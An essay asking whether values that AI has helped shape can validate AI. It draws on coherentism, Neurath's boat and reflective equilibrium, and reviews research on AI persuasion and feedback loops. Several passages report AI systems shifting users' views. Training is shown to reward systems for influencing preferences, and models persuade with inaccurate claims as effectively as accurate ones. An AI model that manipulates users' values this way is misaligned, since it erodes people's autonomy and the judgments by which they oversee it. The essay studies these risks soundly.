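# Can values shaped by AI be used to judge AI? Coherentist replies to the circularity problem

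## What is the circularity problem, and how does a coherentist answer it?

The circularity problem is a difficulty with using human values to judge artificial intelligence (AI). People train AI systems to suit their values and use those same values to decide whether the systems are acceptable, while the systems influence what their users value. This two-way process is called value co-evolution. Critics infer that values AI has helped to shape cannot validate AI, meaning that they cannot give good reason to think a system's values or conduct are acceptable. One group of replies draws on coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit and support one another within a whole system.

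Suppose people consult a chatbot about family quarrels. Its developer pays raters to compare pairs of answers and trains the chatbot on their ratings. On questions about ageing parents, the raters slightly favour answers that put the adult child's own life first. Over the next year, several million users read advice with that lean, and some come to agree with it. The developer then recruits raters for the next version from a population that leans further the same way, and the new version earns higher ratings than the old one. The advice may have improved, or the raters may have become easier to please, and the developer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

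The training method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes the steps for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. People rank a model's outputs. The developer trains a second model on the rankings to predict what people will prefer, and adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly with the second.

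Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the wider worry "performative target shift": an AI system's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. Großmann's example is a gradual drift, through everyday contact, toward greater acceptance of AI systems acting on their own. Developers may unintentionally reward such drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a mathematical model in which preferences change and an AI system can influence them. It shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing users in ways they may not want. The chatbot could earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by getting users to like the advice it already gives. The paper also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and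 finds that each either leans toward unwanted influence or is overly cautious. Someone therefore still has to decide which influence is acceptable, and the critic asks what that person could base the decision on.

### The argument and its contested premise

In steps, the critic's argument runs as follows.

1. People judge AI systems by human values.
2. AI systems have partly produced those values.
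3. What a thing has helped to produce cannot validate that thing.
4. So human values cannot validate AI systems.

Coherentists dispute premise 3. Premise 1 is hard to deny, since any law or professional code that people might use instead also expresses human values. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and a lot depends on what "partly" means. If chatbots had changed only people's attitudes to ageing parents, and people knew it, they could judge the chatbots by everything else they care about. The argument has force when nobody can tell which values have been affected.

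Premise 3 is false as a general rule, though cases like the chatbot make it seem plausible. If reading the advice is what made people approve of it, they would probably have approved of worse advice too, so their approval is poor evidence that the advice is good. But a pupil who learns arithmetic from a teacher can use it to check the teacher's marking. The pupil may find a mistake, and finding none is some evidence that the marking is correct, even though the teacher supplied the standard. In both cases, the value of a favourable verdict seems to depend on whether the standard could have produced an unfavourable one, and where the standard came from doesn't settle that by itself.

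A careful critic can fall back on a narrower and much more plausible premise, that a standard AI has helped to produce cannot validate AI *unless something else supports the standard*. This premise also turns the dispute into a very old one, because the critic can always ask what supports that something else in turn.

### Stopping, going on for ever, or going round

Suppose someone defends the chatbot's advice by pointing out that thoughtful people approve of it. A critic can ask why their approval counts. If the defender answers that these people weigh duty against freedom sensibly, the critic can ask what makes their weighing sensible. Each answer is a further commitment (a moral judgment, principle or background belief that a person accepts and could revise), and the critic can question that one too. Appealing to a procedure doesn't stop the questions. The AI ethicists Gabriel and Keeling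 have proposed aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process.

Philosophers call this the regress of reasons. The chain can stop somewhere, go on for ever, or come back round to where it began.

Foundationalists say that the chain of justification stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. For Descartes these were self-evident truths. Modern versions allow that a foundational belief may turn out to be wrong. In the AI case, a foundationalist might propose "cruelty for fun is wrong" as a stopping point, which would break the circle if AI had not shaped that belief. The belief is about as secure as a moral belief gets, but little follows from it, and it doesn't settle the question of ageing parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia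 of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the same problem with attempts to rest all knowledge on the data of the senses. Depending on how one understands the data, they are either open to doubt or too uninformative to support much.

Brophy rejects foundationalism for AI on different grounds, arguing that language models learn from vast and contradictory data and that nobody can translate moral axioms into code that copes with new situations. These are objections to building AI on axioms, not to judging AI by them. A person can hold as an axiom that cruelty is wrong and test a messily trained system against that belief.

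An endless chain of reasons is unappealing because it seems to require infinitely many beliefs. That leaves circular reasoning, which in its simple form deserves its bad reputation. If A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A, then A can't reassure someone who doubts C, because A itself depends on C. Similarly, nobody would be persuaded by the argument that a chatbot is acceptable because we approve of it, and that our approval is sound because it matches what the chatbot advises.

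The philosopher Laurence BonJour gave a better answer in 1985 by denying that justification passes in a line from one belief to the next. On his holistic view, justification belongs primarily to an entire system of beliefs, which is justified if it is coherent enough. A single belief derives its justification only from its place in that system. The regress then never starts, because it assumed that each belief must get its justification from the one before.

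Coherence here requires beliefs to support one another as well as being consistent. Take three claims: John was at the scene of a robbery, John owns the type of gun the robber used, and John paid a large sum into the bank the next day. None follows logically from the other two, but any two make the third more likely. BonJour's criteria for coherence include logical consistency and the number and strength of such connections. Under these criteria, a system is less coherent if it divides into unconnected parts or contains anomalies it can't explain.

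In the chatbot case, the coherentist asks how well the value, the system's conduct and everything else people believe fit together, rather than whether this AI-shaped value can validate that AI system. Those other beliefs include beliefs about where the value came from. A user who learns that the chatbot's developer tuned it to keep people talking, and who notices that their own view of their parents changed during a year of using it, has an anomaly to explain. The user need not set that knowledge aside, and it may well count against the value. This is a strength of the holistic reply that a critic who imagines a closed loop between user and machine tends to miss.

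The reply still has gaps. A belief can belong to a very coherent system without adding to its coherence, so a new attitude isn't justified just because a person's other attitudes are coherent. It has to fit with them. BonJour also says little about how to weigh one criterion against another. Coherentism also faces the standard objections that many incompatible systems could be equally coherent and that a coherent system might have no contact with anything outside itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most prominent coherentists try to answer these objections by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. That can bring them near to weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen credibility that beliefs already have but cannot create it from nothing.

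### Neurath's boat

Coherentists often compare this to repairing a ship at sea. The image comes from Otto Neurath, an Austrian social scientist and a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers active between the world wars. *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) traces it to a 1913 text on the war economy, where Neurath used it to show how much economists depend on their tradition. The sailors can't dock and rebuild their ship from scratch, so they repair it on the open sea with planks they have on board, "replacing plank after plank and thus changing the shape of the whole".

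Neurath used the image again in 1921, in a polemic against Oswald Spengler's forecast of the decline of the West. He added that when the sailors remove a beam, they must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship as support, and that they build with driftwood as well as old beams. The driftwood means that material can come aboard from outside, so the image was never of a sealed system. The English edition, *Anti-Spengler* (1973), also contains the remark "We must advance, even without certainty!"

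The famous version is in Neurath's *Protocol Sentences* (1932). Protocol sentences are reports of observations, such as "Otto saw a table in the room at 3:15". Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, had held that such reports need no verification and that science can start from them. Neurath disagreed. He argued that scientists have no clean slate and are like sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, "never able to dismantle it in dry-dock". To show that even an observation report may have to be discarded, Neurath invented a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon's left hand writes that there was only a table in the room, while his right hand writes that there was only a bird. At least one report must be discarded, though nothing in either marks it as the false one. Neurath then imagined a machine into which people throw protocol sentences. A bell rings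 when one contradicts the rest, and somebody must either replace the sentence or rebuild the machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* describes the resulting test as a loose coherentist one, under which a statement is correct if people can fit it into the body of statements they have already harmonised. Neurath added that it makes no difference who rebuilds the machine. That is defensible for reports about tables and birds, but much harder to accept for moral commitments when a company whose product is being judged could be the one rebuilding it.

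The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the boat well known in the English-speaking world. Zovko and Renić date his first use of it to 1960, but they themselves quote an essay from 1953, and Verhaegh's *Working from Within* prints notes from November 1944 in which the mariner already appears. In those notes Quine grants that philosophers naturally want a place to stand outside the beliefs they are examining, but answers that there is "no such cosmic exile". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that the boat expresses his view that nobody can assess or ground the methods of science from a standpoint outside science. In 1981 Quine described the sailor as tentatively believing the whole inherited theory while also believing that some unidentified parts of it are wrong. A person who suspects that AI has distorted some of their values, but can't tell which,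 is much like this sailor, and if they threw out every value they would have nothing left to make repairs with.

Zovko and Renić dislike the ship metaphor. They object largely that real ships need a dock and that a crew which removed a plank at sea would drown. That is fair about ships, but it doesn't refute Quine's claim that there is no dock. Their deeper objection is that it is circular to define "reasonable" as whatever a group of scientists accepts, because people first have to discuss what reasonableness is. Quine would presumably reply that this discussion also happens on the ship. That reply is consistent, but it would do little to reassure someone who fears that the whole crew has picked up the same bad habit.

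In these passages Neurath and Quine were writing mainly about science, where new observations keep arriving whether or not anyone likes them. Anyone who applies Neurath's boat to values has to say what plays the role of those observations in ethics.

### Reflective equilibrium

The usual candidate is a person's judgment about a particular case, and the usual method for using such judgments is reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments made under conditions that favour sound judgment. The person then looks for principles that would explain and extend those judgments, and revises the judgments or the principles until the two agree. John Rawls named the method and brought it into moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nelson Goodman had earlier described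 a similar method for logic, in which people give up a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend.

Brophy takes an example from Rawls. A person is drawn to the principle that whatever the majority wants is just, but also judges that no vote may take away someone's freedom of conscience. The person holds the judgment more firmly, so they revise the principle to put certain basic liberties above the will of the majority. Now suppose that the same person has never minded a local ban on the meetings of a small, unpopular sect. Under the revised principle, the ban is unjust. This time the person may hold the principle more firmly and change their judgment. They have then used one judgment to correct the principle and the corrected principle to correct another judgment, which is circular, but few people would call it cheating.

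In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match their initial judgments, making only minor changes. Neither Rawls nor Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the method after Rawls, thought this was enough, because the result could simply summarize the person's prejudices. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as human psychology and how societies work, and any commitment may change. Daniels required that the background theories have some support beyond the judgments they are used to back. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the relevant principles and arguments, so the wide version is an ideal that people approach.

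Background theories can cast doubt on intuitions on both sides of a moral question. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* works through the trolley problem, in which most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. Someone might drop the objection to pushing after learning that it may be an aversion to hands-on harm left over from life in small hunter-gatherer groups. But evolutionary theorists can also explain away the urge to save the greater number, as a shortcut for earning favours in return. The essay also encourages people who train AI systems to work through this process themselves, so that the systems learn a more coherent version of their trainers' morality. That would improve the moral views the systems learn from, but it wouldn't address how the systems later affect their users.

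Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as a coherentist method, though some consider it modestly foundationalist because it gives weight to judgments people actually hold. Brophy argues that developers have already partly adopted it, since they begin with messy judgments, filter them, propose principles, test them and repeat. Brophy thinks the process still lacks revision in both directions. Constitutional AI is a technique in which a model critiques and revises its own answers to fit a written list of principles, but on Brophy's account the principles stay fixed.

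A more basic problem with the chatbot loop is that it never requires anyone to change their mind for a reason. Its raters and its model adjust to each other and will agree after enough rounds, but a user whose views drift after reading a hundred pieces of similar advice has not weighed a principle against a case. Rawls and Daniels defend mutual adjustment by people who reason their way to a fit, and their defence doesn't automatically extend to other processes that end in one.

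### Researchers who welcome co-evolution

Some AI researchers treat value co-evolution as something to build on. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers, most of them from between January 2019 and January 2024, and concluded that researchers often treat alignment as a one-way job of fitting AI to people. They add a second job, aligning humans to AI, by which they mean helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. They also expect human objectives to evolve alongside the technology, and count that as a reason to make alignment two-way. Most of that second job is hard to object to, but if objectives can change too, "adapt" covers both a nurse who learns when to overrule a diagnostic tool and a nurse who stops minding that the tool ignores what patients want, and the definition alone doesn't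 distinguish between them.

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, arguing that imposing human values on a future superintelligence won't work, that human values must adapt to keep pace with AI, and that humans and AI should shape the values of their common society together. If AI does move that fast, we have reason to expect human values to change, but not to think the changed values will be better. The framework leaves the final decision to humans, but it also has automated oversight correct human biases, so the system would already have adjusted the judgment of the people making that decision. A coherentist needn't object to this in itself, since coherentism allows us to use some of our judgments to correct others, but the framework lacks an account of which adjustments count as corrections.

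Two papers that are more worried about the process leave the same gap. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also describes alignment as two-way, and lists as a risk that people may deviate from their own ideal values. The warning makes sense only if people could still recognise those ideals after the drift, which is what the critic doubts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates pairs of users and AI assistants whose values evolve together while their environment drifts and suffers shocks. Alignment of a fixed strength hindered values from adapting in time and could lead to lock-in, where a value becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. A more adaptive approach to alignment reduced the risk. The modellers could call the locked-in values maladaptive because they had built the environment that the values had to fit, but nobody has that kind of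 knowledge of the actual world.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come closest to offering a test. They argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, partly with AI, and that alignment should therefore govern how AI influences that process. They say people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation, and empowering under uncertainty. The chatbot's users could meet the requirements of coherence and reflective endorsement, since they would be reflecting with the values they now have. The test therefore depends mostly on the requirements about grounding and manipulation, and applying those requires some evidence besides the fit between the users and the chatbot.

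## How much do people and AI systems already shape each other's values?

The critic's second premise was that AI systems have partly produced the values people judge them by. The circularity problem is as bad as the critic fears only if AI systems shift people's views, training carries the shifted views back into the systems, and the shifts grow as this repeats. Researchers have plenty of evidence that AI systems shift views, but much less on whether the shifts return through training or grow. People who worry about this loop often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

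### Changing people's minds

The largest experiments test AI systems that researchers have told to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved ratings about 14 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points, or 9.7 after eight hours of coaching.

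The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters mostly because they wrote more. When the researchers held a system to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead disappeared. People's views tended to shift more in conversations with more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell the two apart.

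These are shifts in policy opinions, which are imperfect evidence about values. Someone can turn against a policy after hearing new figures without any change in what they care about, and an AI system that persuades by presenting many facts may mostly be changing opinions in this way. A coherentist should still worry, because background beliefs are commitments too. If a person comes to believe something false about what a policy does, a bad policy can fit well with everything else they think.

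A few smaller experiments measure something closer to values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values chose differently from those who talked to a neutral one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which had only 53 participants, reports large shifts in moral judgments, toward both strictness and leniency, that had grown two weeks later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on people's political behaviour as well.

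The chatbot that gives advice about ageing parents has no instructions to persuade anyone, so experiments on incidental influence match it better. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what those people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same kind of shift from biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

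In both of those studies, the researchers introduced the bias deliberately. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested what a chatbot does by default. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike and a 1968 student protest, either in GPT-4o's ordinary summaries or in Wikipedia's entries. Those who read the AI summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events, even though the information was accurate. The difference was roughly that between a moderate stance and a somewhat liberal one. This is probably the best estimate here of the effect of one ordinary, unprompted exchange, and it is much smaller than the effects in the persuasion results.

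### How long the changes last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants, and 2,782 of them rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

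The loss of about six sevenths of the effect is only partly reassuring, because the effect typically came from a single short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and many people now consult chatbots every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. The answer matters more to the circularity problem than the size of any one shift, because the raters a developer recruits will have had hundreds of such conversations.

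People also resist persuasion when they suspect bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among economists talked to a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue truthfully for that consensus. The chatbot was less persuasive to those who had first read a warning that its training data leaned toward the opposing party. This supports the coherentist's point that beliefs about where a view came from can count against it. But the case is slightly awkward for that point, because the chatbot was arguing for the expert view, and the warning made people less receptive to what may well have been a correction.

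More specific warnings may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings reduce how much of an AI system's bias people take on. It also describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people worked with a biased AI system on a mock diagnosis task. They kept making the system's mistakes after its help ended, although the task was easy enough for them to do well alone.

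### Small nudges to many people

People also use AI systems to edit what they write to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask a language model to polish a social media post. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and told the models to preserve each text's meaning. They then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing.

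The models shifted the texts anyway, mostly in the same directions across model families, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The opinions a model stated were a poor predictor of the bias it added. The correlation between the two was only moderate (0.41), and on atheism they went in opposite directions.

To estimate what such edits do to a whole society, the researchers used a standard model of how opinions spread. Everyone starts with an initial opinion and then updates repeatedly:

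next opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions, as edited by the AI

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that a person keeps on their initial opinion. In the simplest version, everyone is equally stubborn, people who are connected influence one another equally, and each edit moves an opinion a fixed share *s* of the way toward a point the AI treats as neutral. The average opinion then ends up shifted by the bias of a single round of editing multiplied by

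(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)*s*)

If *s* and λ are both 0.1, the network multiplies the bias by about 4.7. If λ is 0.6 instead, the factor is about 0.6, so the network dampens the bias. Amplification therefore depends on how much weight people give to what they read compared with their initial views. In simulations on real social networks, with editing biases measured from an actual model, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

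The researchers measured the bias in the edited texts, but they simulated the shift in collective opinion rather than observing it in people. In the simulation, the AI system never changes, and the shift grows because people influence one another through texts the system has edited. This mechanism would therefore spread an AI system's bias even if no developer ever trained on users' data again.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. They gave it 39 posts that opposed abortion and 39 that supported abortion rights. Grok's explanations backed the post's stance in most cases when the post opposed abortion, but in only 35% when it supported abortion rights. The researchers then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. The imbalance depended on a single guideline, an instruction to challenge "mainstream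 narratives", and was no longer statistically significant without it. This complicates the circularity problem because the values in an AI system need not come from its users. A few employees can also introduce them by adding a sentence to its instructions.

### The return through training

Human judgments get into AI systems because developers deliberately train on them. The critic needs evidence that judgments already shifted by AI also get in and make the next system worse. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closest to showing this in a laboratory, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

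In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers, and it classed 65% of new groups as sad. Fifty new people then did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next they did it with the network: they gave an answer, saw the network's, and decided whether to change their own. By the last block of trials, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad". When other people took the network's place, participants' answers did not drift this way.

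The explanation for the network's exaggeration may also apply to values. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3% tilt toward "sad", it reproduced the 3% tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every group of faces sad. Always giving the more common answer is the best way to match labels that carry no information about the faces. People who rate advice about ageing parents disagree a great deal, so their ratings may be closer to the random labels than to the correct ones, and a slight tilt among the raters could become a strong one in the chatbot. This extrapolates from a small image classifier, and developers train chatbots differently.

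The original 50 people made most of their error early on, answering "more sad" about 57% of the time in the first block and 52% afterwards. The network was trained on all their answers, so it learned a bias that was already fading in them and passed it on to other people.

Most of these experiments tested perception, but one tested social judgment. In that experiment, 100 people looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. The share of trials on which they picked a White man as the most likely financial manager rose from 32% before seeing the pictures to 38% afterward. AI can also improve people's judgment. On a different task, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, but they underestimated how much a biased algorithm had affected them.

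However, Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the second group's shifted answers. They showed that people's answers can influence a network and that a network can influence people's answers, but they did not test the full loop. They also left open whether the effect lasts. Their task had known right answers, unlike questions about duties to parents.

### A year of real conversations

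Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for the loop outside the laboratory. They used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a website. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree that runs from general topics to specific ideas. They then used a language model to pick out the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

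The main measure of diversity is based on how large a branch of the tree is needed to contain two concepts picked at random from users' messages. The score is near 1 if the concepts are typically unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. If the loop narrows people's thinking, the score should fall over time. It should also turn downward when OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on more recent human data.

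Over time, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Both changes were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they don't think this explains the difference for value-laden concepts.

The test for breaks at model updates gave stronger evidence. A gradual change in who uses the site should not bend the trend on the exact day a new version arrives, so a sudden bend suggests that the update caused it. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three updates that the researchers could test. The other measures mostly showed the same pattern, though some were inconclusive for the last GPT-3.5 update. The researchers then looked at the most active 1% of users, controlling for who each user was. All six regressions pointed toward lower diversity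 after updates, but only two results were significant. Those two used secondary measures that ignore most of the tree, and the result on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Even a clean result would not have settled why the updates changed what people type. A new version has learned from newer data, but it also differs from the old one in its tone, its abilities and what it refuses to do, and any of these differences could have an effect. The breaks are therefore evidence that updates affected users, which is again AI influencing people, but weaker evidence that they did so *because* the new model had absorbed its users' shifted views. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and call the evidence early-stage.

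People's prompts are also an imperfect measure of their values. A student who asks for an essay against euthanasia adds to the count regardless of what they believe. These models were versions from 2023 and January 2024, several generations behind current ones, so we can't infer much from either the fall or the rise about the chatbots people use now.

The paper supports its data with a mathematical model of lock-in and a simulation. In the simulation, 100 artificial users repeatedly consulted an artificial authority that had read all their opinions, and they converged near one extreme on each of four topics. This shows how a loop could amplify itself. But the same small language model played both the users and the authority, and it may well have been more deferential than people.

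### Are people becoming more alike?

Another possible sign of a loop is that people who use the same few AI systems start to resemble one another. The clearest evidence concerns writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analysed more than 880,000 texts. After the release of ChatGPT, writing complexity varied less from author to author in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The amount of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the decline for the stories and abstracts, but the study found no such link for the news articles. Variety among the abstracts had already been falling before ChatGPT appeared.

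They also had language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. This reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50% across datasets and models, but preserved the core content.

This is weak evidence about values, because people whose prose had become uniform could still disagree as much as before about a question like assisted dying. The finding that content survives doesn't show that values are unchanged either. Sourati and colleagues measured content by comparing numerical representations of a text's overall meaning, and a text can stay close to the original on that measure while its stance softens. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that editing did shift stances. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that extensive AI use produced a 70% change in the stance of essays, from for or against to neutral.

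A drift toward neutrality is a kind of convergence, but it doesn't look much like the confident extremes in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people and GPT-4, also counts against the idea that conversations with AI simply harden people's existing views. If AI systems do homogenise values, they might do it by making people less sure of any distinctive views they hold. That would be harder to notice than polarisation and would probably draw fewer complaints.

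### Simpler values

All the experiments so far treat a value as a position on a scale that AI can push up or down. *The message hidden within the pattern* (2026) is about a change that such scales would miss. It argues that there are two ways to bring machines and human values into line. Developers can make machines sensitive to everything people care about, which is very hard, or people can come to care about simpler things that are easier for machines to satisfy. The paper calls the second "reverse alignment" and holds that it is already under way.

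The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this mechanism value capture. It begins when someone replaces a rich value with a simplified proxy that a system can measure and maximise. The people who held the original value then adopt the proxy, often without noticing. Suppose a woman wants to be a good daughter, which for her involves patience, honesty, turning up, and knowing when to leave her father alone. She uses an AI assistant that schedules calls and reports how many she has made this month. After a year, she feels she is a good daughter when the number is high. Her values have shifted to match what the assistant measures, so it now serves them almost perfectly without having improved.

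If this happens widely, it is a serious problem for anyone who validates AI by how well it fits human values, because the fit improves as those values become simpler. User ratings would rise, and so would agreement between raters. But the argument describes a mechanism without measuring it, and simplification can also be harmless. A nurse can follow a hospital checklist, which is a crude proxy for good care, without coming to believe that care consists of ticking boxes. To find value capture, researchers would have to show that people had lost the ability or the inclination to appeal to the fuller value when the proxy misled them. They could ask for reasons as well as ratings, and see whether the woman still objects when the assistant counts a two-minute call made from a car park.

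### An experiment on the whole loop

AI systems demonstrably shift people's opinions, usually only slightly when no one has told them to persuade, and some of the shift can last for months. The evidence so far only suggests that shifted views return to AI systems through training and grow with each round. It consists of one laboratory chain, one noisy set of conversations and some simulations. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised experiments with human participants. They think AI companies are best placed to run them, though outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows.

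To measure the whole loop, such an experiment would have to randomise the retraining as well as the exposure. Researchers could recruit a few dozen separate groups of people and give most of the groups their own copy of the same chatbot for a year. They would retrain some copies every month on ratings from the group using them, retrain others just as often on ratings from people who had never used them, and leave the rest unchanged. The remaining groups would have no chatbot.

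Comparing groups with an unchanging chatbot to groups with none would show how far AI shifts people's values. Comparing the two kinds of retraining would show whether it matters that the ratings came from people the chatbot had already influenced. If the gap between the two kinds kept widening over the months, the loop would be amplifying itself, and if it levelled off, the loop would be real but limited. The researchers would need many groups, because each loop counts as a single observation however many people are in it. To detect value capture, they would have to ask participants to explain their moral judgments in their own words. They would also have to test everyone again some months after removing the chatbots.

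## When is mutual adjustment a virtuous circle, and when a vicious one?

Nelson Goodman admitted that his method for logic, in which people adjust rules and inferences to each other, contains a circle. "But this circle is a virtuous one," he wrote. The encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* illustrates this with Aristotle's rules, which later philosophers amended after noticing that some allowed unacceptable inferences. For example, Aristotle's rules allow the argument that all unicorns are horses and all unicorns have horns, so some horses have horns. Logicians now require that the group named in the premises has members.

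The circle did some good here because people could reject the conclusion about horses while the old rule still allowed it. Someone who accepted every inference Aristotle's rules permit, just because they permit it, would have found that the rules and inferences agreed perfectly and learned nothing from it.

*Circularity*, an essay on circular reasoning in science, quotes Kirwan's 1807 definition of a vicious circle, in which one point is proved by another and the other is proved "solely by the first". The essay itself counts a circle as vicious only if it leads to a contradiction, and argues that anyone who objects to a circle has to show that it does harm. That demand is fair, but a chatbot and its raters can agree without contradiction and both be wrong, so Kirwan's definition is closer to what the critic fears. Whether the circle does harm depends on whether anything outside it supports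 the chatbot or the raters.

### Asking a source to vouch for itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses his example to introduce arguments that defend a source of belief with premises drawn from that source. William Alston, who named this problem, was less worried by it than one might expect (Alston 1986, *Epistemic Circularity*).

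Alston's main example is sense perception. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the window, I can check by looking for myself or at a photograph, but either way I have to use my eyes. If I check a large sample of such beliefs and find that 97% are true, I have an argument that perception is reliable, although I relied on perception for every check.

The conclusion isn't one of the premises, so this is not the plain fallacy of assuming what one sets out to prove. Alston thought the argument could even justify its conclusion. Perhaps a person is justified in believing the goldfinch is there just because they see it and have no reason to doubt their eyes. If so, their premises are justified without their first establishing that perception is reliable, and those premises can support the conclusion.

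Such an argument can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts perception, because they will doubt its premises too. And someone who keeps asking what justifies each premise will eventually have to cite the reliability of perception, which does commit the plain fallacy. Alston concluded that nobody can reach "full reflective assurance" about a source like perception. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) calls his overall position "surprisingly divided". He was harsher in a later book. He pointed out that a believer in crystal balls could construct the same kind of argument, so it doesn't help anyone tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones.

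Alston's leniency helps a defender of AI-shaped values very little, because he meant it for what he called basic sources, where any otherwise good argument for the source's reliability must use premises drawn from it. Perception and memory are plausible examples. A chatbot isn't one, because people can assess its advice about ageing parents without consulting it. Even the judgment of people who have used the chatbot for a year isn't a basic source, as long as it can be checked against the judgment of people who have never used it or a record of what the users thought beforehand. Moral judgment as a whole may well be basic. If AI came to shape all of it, the defender could truthfully say that no other check existed, but people would then badly need one.

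According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who has reason to think a source unreliable loses their justification for beliefs based on it, and can't regain that justification by reasoning from those same beliefs. The experiments on AI influence give people such a reason on topics where a chatbot has a measurable lean. A user who learns of the lean, thinks it over and still agrees with the chatbot has removed the doubt only if they drew on something other than the judgments the chatbot may have influenced.

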